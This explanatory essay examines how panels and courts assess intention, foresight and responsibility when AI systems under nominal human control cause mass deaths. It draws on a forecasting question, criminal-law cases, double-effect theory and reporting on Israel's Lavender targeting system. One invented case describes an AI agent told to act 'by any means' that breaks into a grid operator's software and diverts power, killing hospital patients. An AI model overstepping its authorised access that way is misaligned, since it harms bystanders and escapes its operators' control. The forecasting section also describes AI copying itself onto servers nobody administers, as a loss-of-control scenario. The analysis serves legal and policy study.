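# Judging intent and responsibility when AI systems under nominal human control cause mass harm

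## What an investigation has to decide

When an AI system contributes to killing or injuring many people, a human is usually formally in charge of it, such as an officer who approves targets or an engineer on shift. Investigators then have to decide whether that person intended the harm, foresaw it without wanting it, or did neither. Prison sentences, compensation and relations between states can depend on the answer. The decision is difficult because that person may have had little real control over the system, and many other people, from programmers to ministers, will have influenced what it did.

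A forecasting question published in August 2024 reduces this problem to a few lines. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions useful to policymakers, had interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The interviewees named events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Staff then rewrote most of these suggestions as questions that somebody could later settle with a yes or a no. The set appears in *Conditional Trees* (2024) by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues. The question with the code CX50 has three conditions, and all of them must come true by 2050:

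- AI systems cause the deaths of more than one million people, in a single incident or in related incidents within one year.
- A panel of experts finds that these deaths were not the intention of any human with "at least nominal control over the relevant decisions" of the AI systems, "if such humans exist".
- Within two years, a panel of experts finds that the world's response has cut the probability of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%.

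Seven superforecasters put the chance of all this at 6% on average. They also rated CX50 the most informative of the questions they compared, expecting its answer to remove 6.34% of their uncertainty about extinction, against 3.55% for the second-ranked question. One respondent's strong opinion raised that score, and the AI specialists never received the question, so the numbers are weak evidence about the future. They do show that a panel's finding about intention can matter a good deal.

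The expert whose interview produced CX50 suggested a scenario in which powerful AI systems come to control many things in the physical world, with lethal consequences, and governments respond too weakly. The examples were a military that loses control of its systems, a war that AI causes, and some other lethal accident. The expert did not propose a panel. The question writers had to keep the expert's meaning while making the question possible to settle, and they looked for cases that would produce a misleading "yes". For example, a government might deliberately use AI weapons to kill a million people. The condition about intention excludes this case because it would reach the death toll without being the loss of control that the expert feared.

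The words "if such humans exist" cover the opposite extreme, in which no person has even formal authority over an AI system, for example because it has copied itself onto servers that nobody administers. The panel would then have no one's intention to examine, and without those words it might conclude that it could not answer. The wording means the condition holds automatically in such a case, so the most complete loss of control still counts.

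### The questions inside the condition about intention

The condition reads like a single test, but a panel would have to answer several questions before it could apply it.

An investigation would have to determine what the humans intended. A general who sends an autonomous force to kill two thousand enemy soldiers intends some deaths. If the force kills a million civilians instead, then on a natural reading he did not intend those deaths. The question is harder for a planner who wants only to destroy a dam but knows that the flood will drown a city. CX50 has no definition of intention that would settle whether knowing that the deaths will follow counts as intending them.

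The panel would then have to identify who had control. "Nominal control" means formal authority over a system's decisions, whether or not the person could in practice have changed them. The phrase "at least" suggests that real power is a higher level of control, but a hacker who seizes a weapon system has full power over it without any formal authority. The wording does not make clear whether the hacker's intention counts.

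An investigation also has to decide which decisions are relevant. Before an AI system kills anyone, people have decided to buy it, connect it to weapons or machinery, set its limits and leave it running, and different people usually make these decisions. A panel that looks at all of them may end up examining a government's cabinet, not just the operator who made the last one.

CX50 also assumes that the AI system made decisions, but many systems only rank options for a human to choose from. In those cases, panel members could disagree about whether the human made the decision or merely passed on the system's.

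Finally, somebody has to judge, and CX50 provides for "a panel of experts" but does not specify who appoints it, how it votes or how sure it must be. Lawyers, soldiers and computer scientists would have different ideas of intention.

Small changes in wording can reverse the result. McCaslin and colleagues' short summary of CX50 describes the deaths as "not intended by any humans" and omits the full text's reference to control. Suppose an extremist outside the army feeds false data to the army's AI system to provoke a massacre that the officers in charge do not want. The condition fails under the summary because a human intended the deaths, but it probably holds under the full text because the officers did not intend them.

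### Five kinds of responsibility

If an investigation finds that nobody in charge intended the deaths, most questions of responsibility remain open, because "responsibility" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Legal responsibility includes criminal guilt and civil liability, and where a government is involved, the responsibility of the state itself is also in question.

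An invented accident shows how these can differ. An AI system runs the floodgates of a state-owned dam near a border, and a duty engineer must approve every large release. One stormy night, a faulty sensor reports that the reservoir is about to overflow, and the system proposes opening all the gates. The engineer has twelve seconds to decide and sees only an approval button, which she presses. The flood drowns four hundred people in the neighbouring country. The dam's director had cut the approval time from ten minutes to twelve seconds, although a safety officer had warned him in writing that this could kill people downstream. The private company that supplied the system knew that the sensor misread in heavy rain, and told no one. A treaty obliges the state to warn its neighbour before any large release, but it gave no warning.

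Causal responsibility means only that something helped bring about the deaths. Porter and colleagues recommend testing for it with the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test. An investigator lists a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the flood. A condition is a cause if the set would not have been enough without it. The rain, the sensor, the system's proposal and the engineer's click are all causes. The director's decision is also a cause if an engineer with ten minutes would have spotted the error. The test doesn't rank causes, and a cause need not be a person.

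Moral responsibility also requires that a person could, in practice, have chosen not to cause the harm and was in a position to foresee it. Porter and colleagues then distinguish between being the author of an event, which entitles others to ask for one's reasons, and deserving blame for it, which also requires falling short of a duty or a standard of care. The engineer has a strong defence, since she could neither check the reading nor foresee the flood. The director chose freely and had a written warning. On this account, the AI system cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise.

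A criminal conviction generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk). None of the people at the dam wanted anybody to drown, so a charge of intentional killing would fail against any of them. The director could still face a charge based on recklessness, because he read the warning and went ahead. Some regulatory offences require no guilty state of mind.

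Civil liability determines who must pay. In common-law countries, victims usually sue for negligence. They must show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their loss, and that the loss was of a kind the duty was meant to prevent. The supplier's silence about the sensor is an obvious basis for a claim. The public body that runs the dam may also have to pay for its employees' negligence, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is vicarious responsibility. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, describes vicarious responsibility as a case where someone answers for harm they did not contribute to.

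State responsibility has its own rules. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by a United Nations body of legal experts, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The engineer and the director work for the state, and nobody sent the warning that the treaty requires, so both conditions are met. Nobody's state of mind matters unless the obligation refers to intention. The supplier is a private company, so its silence is not ordinarily the state's conduct, but the state is still responsible for the missing warning.

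If a panel applied the CX50 wording to this flood, leaving aside the death toll, it would find that no one in charge intended the deaths. The director might still go to prison, the supplier might owe compensation, and the state would owe reparation to its neighbour.

Role responsibility, the last of Hart's categories, covers the tasks and duties that come with a post. An investigator usually has to establish these early, since we can't say the engineer failed to check the sensor if checking it was never her job. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), an article on civilian harm by military teams of humans and AI, the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI also includes "virtue responsibility", meaning how trustworthy a person or organisation is. That may help to explain a disaster, but a bad reputation does not prove that anyone caused it.

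### In, on and out of the loop

Whether the engineer could have acted differently depends on how much control she had, which officials often describe in terms of a loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, defines three such terms for weapons. A weapon with a human *in* the loop delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop selects targets and delivers force by itself, while an operator oversees it and can override it. A weapon with the human *out of* the loop does both without any human input.

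DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that these labels depend on where one draws the loop. He uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the loop includes steering and switching the system on, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only the control of speed and distance, the driver is on the loop, watching. Likewise, the dam engineer is in the loop for the release as a whole, and at best on it for the adjustments the system makes once the gates are open. Two people could also classify human control of the same weapon differently. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The American jurist James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop in some way, because humans write the code and choose to deploy the machine.

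DiNapoli's other objection, that the loop sets no minimum standard for what the human does, matters more for an investigation. An operator who understands the situation and one who presses a button whenever a light comes on both count as "in the loop". He gives the example of C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator authorises the engagement, but has so little time to do so that some critics regard the human as out of the loop. Human Rights Watch had already addressed this problem by classing a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is too limited to matter. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, warned in 2012 that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

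A more useful contrast is between nominal and effective control. People have effective control when they have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems in safety-critical tasks such as drone flight, applies a similar standard, under which overseers must be able to detect faulty outputs and malfunctions and intervene in time to prevent harm. Restricting what overseers can do may improve safety, but it also weakens the causal link between their actions and a crash, and in extreme cases leaves them as scapegoats.

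By this standard the engineer had the authority and presumably the competence, but neither the information nor the time. Her control was nominal. The director never touched the gates that night, yet he had months in which to restore the ten-minute window, and a memo that told him why he should. Effective control can therefore lie with someone whom a diagram of the loop leaves out. (International lawyers also use "effective control" for a state's direction of armed groups that are not part of its forces, which is a separate question.)

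CX50 requires only nominal control, so its panel would have to examine what the engineer intended as well as what the director did. This is a sensible way to catch anyone who used a formal position to kill on purpose. But if the panel finds that the engineer had no such intent, it will have learned very little about how the flood happened.

### Who investigates

Several kinds of body might take up a case like this, and they answer different questions. A criminal court decides whether a particular person is guilty of a particular offence. A civil court decides who owes compensation. A military inquiry tells commanders what went wrong and may lead to disciplinary action or charges. Safety boards look for causes and recommend changes, and generally leave blame to others. Governments set up public inquiries after disasters to produce an official account and draw lessons. United Nations fact-finding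 missions collect evidence of violations of international law, sometimes without access to the site. The International Court of Justice rules on disputes between states that have accepted its authority. The judges of a forecasting question decide only whether its conditions were met.

Two such bodies can study the same event and stress different causes. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that the Navy mainly blamed the crew's complacency, over-confidence and failure to follow procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The two findings are compatible, but the second gives readers a reason to look beyond the crew and ask who bought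 and approved the screens.

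## Intention: goals, means and accepted side effects

Lawyers use two definitions of intention. A person *directly intends* an outcome if it is their goal or a means to it. They *obliquely intend* an outcome if they don't want it but know that it is virtually certain to follow from what they do. A planner who destroys a dam, knowing that the flood will drown people in a city, directly intends the breach and obliquely intends the drownings. A court or inquiry that counts only direct intention would find that he did not intend to kill anyone.

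The choice affects how severely the law treats him. *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), on English homicide law, ranks intention as the most culpable state of mind, followed by recklessness and then negligence.

People often confuse intention with motive, which is the reason for pursuing a goal. One officer may shell a village out of revenge and another to win promotion, but both intend to kill the villagers. Intention also differs from desire. The philosophical paper *The Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that someone who bombs civilians to win a war may regret the killings and still intend them. A person can also want a death and cause it without intending to. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner discuss such a case in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018).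 Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him. The thought agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

Foresight is a belief about what will happen. Everyone agrees that foreseeing a possible harm is different from intending it, but people disagree about whether the same is true of harms that a person foresees as certain.

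### The terror bomber and the tactical bomber

Philosophers usually use two bomber pilots to explain the difference between aiming at a harm and accepting it as a side effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Both are equally certain to kill the same number of people. According to The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Michael Bratman developed the pair from Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War and from similar cases by Jonathan Bennett.

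The pilots would have reacted differently if the civilians had all reached shelters in time. The terror bomber's raid would have failed, and he would have had a reason to return. The tactical bomber's raid would have gone just as well, and he could have been glad that the civilians were safe.

Under the doctrine of double effect, usually credited to Thomas Aquinas, causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version has four conditions. The action must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect. Michael Walzer added in 1977 that the person must accept extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm.

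An investigator should not excuse foreseen harm just because it was unintended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may intend only to relieve the pain, but kidney stones could not justify the patient's death.

It can also be hard to separate a means from its side effects, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of closeness. Anscombe held that someone who bombs a munitions factory merely foresees the deaths of the civilians there, but Dumitrescu (2019) disputes this in *Double Effect, Pacifism and Intentions*. Suppose the enemy could rebuild the factory in a week but would need years to train new workers. A planner who chose the target for that reason would be relying on the workers' deaths, even if the order named only the building. Experiments also suggest that people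 are more likely to call a result intentional when they morally disapprove of it.

### Whether virtual certainty is enough

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the boy died. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. In English law, an intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder. The trial judge told the jury that they could find that intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and that the proper test was whether he had recognised serious harm as a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention. They replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

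Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, conceded that the test may let some terrorists escape a murder conviction. If a bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, the bomber probably didn't foresee that death as virtually certain. Steyn thought this tolerable because a judge can impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

It is still unclear whether foreseeing that a result is certain amounts to intending it or is only evidence of intent. Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But the Canadian Bar Association's *Translating Intent and the Concept of Desire in International Criminal Law* describes the Lords as reluctant to include such knowledge in the definition of intent, and says they treat it as a fact from which a jury may infer intent. On that reading, jurors could accept that a defendant knew death was certain and still find that he did not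 intend it.

The argument for counting virtually certain results as intended is that the person chose them. Suppose a man bombs an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be happy for the passengers to survive, but he knows they won't. He had as much power to spare them as someone who wanted them dead, and he chose a plan that included their deaths. If only goals and means counted as intended, he could escape a finding of intention by describing his goal narrowly enough.

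The best argument against treating certainty as intention comes from the law of war. That law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. It tolerates civilian deaths from an attack on a military target if the attacker doesn't expect them to be excessive in relation to the military advantage, as the retired US Army lawyer Geoffrey Corn (2024) explains in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*. If certainty amounts to intention, every commander who lawfully orders a strike knowing that some civilians will die intends to kill them. That would erase the distinction between deliberate attacks on civilians and accepted side effects, which this body of law depends on.

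These arguments suit different purposes. A homicide court must decide whether the defendant chose the death, while a military lawyer needs to know what the attack was aimed at. Steyn himself accepted that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law. The condition in CX50 is meant to separate a loss of control from deliberate use. A government that releases AI weapons knowing that a million bystanders will certainly die has not lost control of them, so a CX50 panel would do better to count oblique intention as intent.

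### Article 30 and "wilful" attacks

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes and other mass atrocities under a treaty called the Rome Statute. Article 30, which Public.Law's *Rome Statute* reproduces, contains its general rule on states of mind. Unless the Statute provides otherwise, a person is liable "only if the material elements are committed with intent and knowledge". The article defines these terms as follows:

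- A person has intent in relation to conduct if he or she "means to engage in the conduct".
- A person has intent in relation to a consequence if he or she "means to cause that consequence". Intent is also present if the person does not mean to cause it but "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".
- Knowledge means "awareness that a circumstance exists", or awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

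The second definition covers both direct and oblique intention. The ICC's judges at first disagreed about whether it went further. In 2007, a pre-trial chamber held in the case of Thomas Lubanga that Article 30 also covers *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk. The same chamber declined to rely on the concept in the Katanga case a year later, as Badar (2009) recounts in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*. The judges who tried Katanga followed a narrower ruling in the Bemba case. Their 2014 judgment, excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, an online legal library, sets the standard at near but not absolute certainty, "otherwise known as 'oblique intention'". In the recorded lecture *ICC Statute Article 30(2)(b)*, Porro (2017) traces the same standard to the Lubanga appeal judgment of December 2014.

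The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had taken a broader view of attacks on civilians. General Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years while they shelled and sniped at the city. The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) applied a rule from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The judges adopted the official commentary's reading of that word, which covers a person who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening", but excludes ordinary negligence. Later ICTY judgments against Pavle Strugar and Radovan Karadžić also included recklessness, according to the Case Matrix Network.

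The Galić judges also required proof that the attacker knew "or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" is the usual language of negligence, so their standard is less strict about the attacker's knowledge that the victims were civilians than about the decision to attack them.

The two courts disagree partly because they apply different texts. The ICTY was interpreting "wilfully", whereas the Rome Statute punishes "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians. The offences also differ in structure. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) notes that the Protocol's crime requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute's crime consists of the conduct alone. A commander who aims at civilians and misses is therefore guilty at the ICC. Since that crime needs no victims, the attacker's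 purpose is most of what makes the conduct criminal, which leaves less room to accept a weaker mental state.

The Rome Statute also treats the two bombers differently. The terror bomber commits the crime of attacking civilians. The tactical bomber commits a different crime only if he knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Corn argues that neither crime covers recklessness, but national courts may go further. Under US military law, for instance, a grossly negligent attack that kills someone can be manslaughter.

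### A definition that can be calculated

The cases of the airliner bomber and the two pilots suggest that an investigator can identify direct intention by asking whether the person would still have acted if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define this idea formally. They assume that a person assigns probabilities to the possible effects of each action and a utility to each resulting state of the world. The utility is a number for how much the person values that state. The person then chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

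Let U(a) be the expected utility of the chosen action *a*. Let O be an outcome, or a set of outcomes, and let *b* be an alternative action. In the simplest case, the person intends to affect O by doing *a* if:

U(a) ≤ U(b, with O fixed as *a* would have made it)

In other words, once O is settled, the person has no further reason to prefer *a*.

For example, suppose each pilot gains 100 if he achieves his goal. The tactical bomber wants to destroy a factory, and the terror bomber wants the enemy to surrender. Each loses 20 if civilians die, because both dislike killing them, and 5 for making the flight. The terror bomber believes that the deaths will cause the surrender. Either pilot could stay at base instead.

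| | Flies the raid | Stays at base | Stays, but the goal is achieved anyway | Stays, but the civilians die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical bomber | 75 | 0 | 100 | −20 |
| Terror bomber | 75 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

Both pilots would stay at base if somebody else achieved their goal, so both intend the goal. If the civilians were going to die anyway, the tactical bomber would still fly, because flying is worth 75 to him and staying is worth −20, so he does not intend their deaths. The terror bomber would stay at base in that case, because the deaths would bring about the surrender without him, making staying worth 80 and flying only 75. He therefore intends the deaths, even though he dislikes them as much as the tactical bomber does.

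Suppose Louis bombs a restaurant table because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant the bomb to kill one if the other were going to die anyway, so the simple test would imply that he intended neither death. In their full definition, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, once fixed, would remove his reason to act, and they count every outcome in that set as intended. They also require that the person thought the outcome possible and valued it at least as highly as the other possible outcomes. So a surgeon who intends to affect whether a patient survives doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation goes wrong.

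The result depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. Suppose the tactical bomber could also have attacked at night, when the factory was empty, but at a risk to his crew that he values at −30. The night raid is worth 65 to him, less than the day raid, so he flies by day. He intended to destroy the factory if the alternative is staying at base, and to protect his crew if the alternative is the night raid, because he would have gone at night if the crew had been safe either way. An investigator who never considers the night raid will miss that he protected his crew at the civilians' expense.

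Whether a harm counts as intended also depends on how finely the investigator divides up events. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model treats "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" as separate events, the person intended only the collision, but if it contains only the death, the person intended the death. This is the problem of closeness again, and the mathematics doesn't solve it.

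The definition covers only direct intention. Under it, the tactical bomber doesn't intend the civilian deaths, even though he knows for certain that they will happen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately, by how much the action raised the probability of the harm compared with an alternative, and they reduce the blame if the alternative was burdensome. The bomber's raid raised the probability from zero to one, so he could bear a great deal of blame for deaths he did not intend.

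### Inferring intention from evidence

Investigators don't have a table of an officer's utilities, and they rarely have a confession. Corn notes that a defendant facing strong direct evidence of intent has good reason to plead guilty. Contested trials therefore depend mostly on circumstantial evidence. To convict, judges must rule out every reasonable explanation other than guilt.

A written order can mislead as evidence of intent when it is read on its own. The Croatian general Ante Gotovina ordered his artillery commander to attack the city of Knin, and prosecutors at the ICTY treated the order as near-conclusive proof that he meant to hit civilians. The order was ambiguous without the list of targets. The artillery commander explained that his forces had already picked out military targets in the city, and that he understood the order to mean those targets. The appeal judges overturned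 Gotovina's conviction in 2012.

The target can also be evidence of intention. Corn accepts that the damage alone may prove an intention to attack civilians if nothing in the area had any conceivable military value and nothing suggests a mistake. He also imagines a commander who strikes an enemy field kitchen inside a school full of children. The kitchen is a military target, but the imbalance between its military value and the harm to the children would justify a finding that the commander knew the harm would be excessive. The ICTY went further in Galić's case and held that an apparently disproportionate attack may show that civilians were the real target.

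Repetition strengthens the inference that harm was intended, because mistakes should not keep producing the same result. An ICTY (2006) summary of Galić's appeal records that he faced charges over a long campaign of shelling and sniping, and that the trial judges convicted him of violence whose primary purpose was to spread terror. AI systems weaken this reasoning, because a program that mistakes ambulances for military trucks will hit ambulances repeatedly without anyone wanting it to. The pattern becomes evidence about a commander's intention only once he learns of it.

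An ignored warning is good evidence of recklessness but poor evidence of intent to harm. In the invented flood, the memo to the dam director shows that he knew of a danger, but the case that he wanted anyone to drown would be much stronger if he had also switched off the sirens downstream. Conversely, the more a commander did to protect civilians, both in the attack and in general, the less plausible it is that he meant to kill them.

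Conduct after the harm is also evidence of intent. Corn recommends looking at whether a commander investigated suspected violations and learned from them, or ignored and even encouraged them. Deleted records are harder to interpret, because an officer who was only careless also has a reason to delete them. Evidence of motive, such as a plan to clear an area of its inhabitants, makes it easier to believe that an attack on their homes was deliberate.

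### Two delegated acts

Suppose an AI system sends a colonel a list of eighty buildings it has labelled command posts. He approves the list without opening it. One building is a clinic, and thirty patients die in the strike.

The colonel intended to attack whatever was on the list, but he had no belief about the clinic. He would have approved the list even if the patients were going to die without the attack, so their deaths were neither his goal nor his means. He obliquely intended civilian deaths only if he knew they were virtually certain, which depends on what he knew about the system's error rate. On the ICC's current reading of Article 30, he would probably escape conviction for attacking civilians. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that this threshold is increasingly unsuited to autonomous military operations.

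A prosecutor using the ICTY's standard could argue that a man who refuses to look at the list accepts whatever he might have seen there, but even that argument may fail. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises work by the legal scholar Marta Bo, who argues that *dolus eventualis* will often not cover people who work with targeting machines, because automation changes the conditions in which they think and make decisions. A colonel who trusts the system may never imagine a wrong entry, and so never accept the risk of one. The conclusion changes if he left the list unopened because he suspected what was on it, or if he set the criteria himself so that clinics would qualify.

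The other case involves an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself. During a heatwave, a factory manager tells the agent to keep the plant supplied with electricity "by any means". The agent gets into the grid operator's software and diverts power from a nearby district. As a result, a hospital loses power and forty patients die.

Intending a means involves adopting it as part of a plan, so a person who authorises any means doesn't intend all of them. The manager can't have adopted something that never occurred to him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition leads to the same conclusion, because it requires him to have thought the outcome possible. His intentions don't depend on whether the agent had any. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raises a milder version of the problem in *AI and the Law* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Law Commission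 publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Commission's example is a company whose AI system sends investors statements that no human has checked, which makes intent or knowledge hard to prove.

The phrase "by any means" can still be incriminating, depending on what the speaker expected. A gang leader who tells a subordinate to silence a witness by any means intends murder if both of them understand that murder is the likely method. The manager's position would be similar if he knew that the only spare electricity was the hospital's. Investigators may have better evidence than usual, because agents often keep a record of their instructions and plans. If the agent described the diversion in advance and the manager replied "go ahead", he adopted the blackout as his means. Whether he also intended the deaths, at least obliquely, would depend on what he knew about the hospital and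 its backup generators.

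## Foresight: known risks, ignored risks and known error rates

When nobody wanted a harm, the law grades people by how clearly they foresaw it. Suppose a major commands drones that destroy rocket launchers at night. An AI system identifies the launchers from the air, and the drones strike without further approval. The army's testers have reported that the system mistakes every water tanker for a launcher. The major has read their report and knows that a tanker visits a nearby village each night, but she switches the system on. A drone hits the tanker and kills nine people queuing for water.

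The major acted with *knowledge*. She was aware that the deaths were virtually certain, which is also the test for oblique intention. Each version below changes one fact in this story:

- *Wilful blindness:* The major doesn't read the report. Her deputy has hinted that it contains bad news about tankers, and she tells him to lock it away so that she can deny having known. Common-law courts often treat someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it as if they had known it.
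- *Recklessness:* The testers found that the system mistakes one tanker in twenty. The major reads this, realises that she may kill villagers, and takes the risk without a good enough reason.
- *Negligence:* The report arrives in a pile of forty others and the major never opens it. It doesn't occur to her that the system might confuse the two vehicles, though a reasonable commander would have asked.
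- *No fault:* The testers showed the system hundreds of tankers and it made no mistakes. The major reads this and goes ahead.

Lawyers in civil-law countries such as Germany also use *dolus eventualis*, the acceptance of a foreseen risk. In the one-in-twenty version, the major has this state of mind if she thinks "if it hits the tanker, so be it". If she thinks "it could happen, but it won't tonight", a German lawyer would usually call her consciously negligent. A common-law court could still find her reckless, because she knew of the risk and took it. The label matters because willingly taking the risk of causing death is enough for manslaughter in Germany, where it is a form of intentional homicide, as the legal scholar Marta Bo notes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter on the criminal responsibility of programmers.

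Common-law countries also disagree with one another about recklessness, for example about whether a person must foresee that harm is probable or only that it is possible. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions* compares the tests in several countries and finds none clearly better than the one already used in the Australian state of Victoria.

In war, whether there is a crime at all can depend on these boundaries. According to Bo, a programmer whose negligence leads to civilian deaths commits no war crime, and lawyers still dispute whether a reckless programmer commits one under the Rome Statute.

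### How precisely must someone foresee the harm?

All of these tests refer to "the harm", and their results depend on how an investigator describes it. The major could not have foreseen that a drone would kill one particular family at ten past two on a Tuesday morning, but she could have foreseen that people would die, since her drones carry explosives. A defence lawyer will prefer the narrow description and a prosecutor the broad one.

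The legal tests mostly use something in between. As Bo explains, the test in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, is whether the result fell within the risk that a reckless person knew about, or that a negligent person should have known about. Under some German theories, the test is whether conditions of a certain type generally produce effects of that kind. Both approaches deal with types of event, so the question for the major is whether she could foresee a strike on a tanker that the system had mistaken for a launcher. The German theories leave open whether to judge this by what the accused actually knew, what an informed observer would have known, or a mixture.

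A sensible rule is to describe the harm at the level of detail at which somebody could have prevented it. The major could not have protected one particular family, but she could have kept the drones away from anything shaped like a tanker. Investigators should also take the description from documents that predate the harm, such as a test report, because people who know the outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias).

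### Lavender

The problem of description becomes harder when an organisation knows how often its system errs but not which of its outputs are wrong. Israeli intelligence officers have described this situation in Gaza. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted 240, the Israeli army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. In earlier wars it had reserved such attacks for senior commanders, a few dozen people whom analysts could investigate one by one. The new policy required tens of thousands of names, so the army used an AI system called Lavender to find them.

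Abraham (2024) revealed the system in *‘Lavender’*, an article published by the left-leaning Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. He relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

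The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains how the scoring works in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with him and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock. In this method, called positive-unlabelled learning, developers start with data on a few confirmed militants, including their phone use, movements, payments and family ties. The software then scores everyone else by how closely their data resembles the militants'. Officers choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

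Civilians can resemble militants in the data used to identify targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) points to a book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, which describes a very similar "target machine". The book's grounds for suspicion include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Many civilians do both in a war. Abraham's sources said that Lavender wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

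The army knew about such errors. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. After that, officers could act on its lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and approved dozens a day. He checked only that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. That check could not detect a man whom Lavender had flagged by mistake.

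At its peak, the list contained about 37,000 people. The error rate comes from a sample of the list itself, so it is legitimate to multiply the two numbers:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 wrong entries

This is only an estimate. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, chance alone could have made the measured rate about 3.4 percentage points too high or too low, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong entries. Other reported facts suggest a higher number. On days when officers ran short of targets, they lowered the threshold, which should have added entries with a higher error rate than the sample's. The training data also included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom one of Abraham's sources did not consider militants. Affiliation with Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target, so some of the 90% counted as correct may also have been civilians.

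### What the Israeli military denies, and what later evidence adds

The IDF, the Israeli military, rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and not a list of people it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

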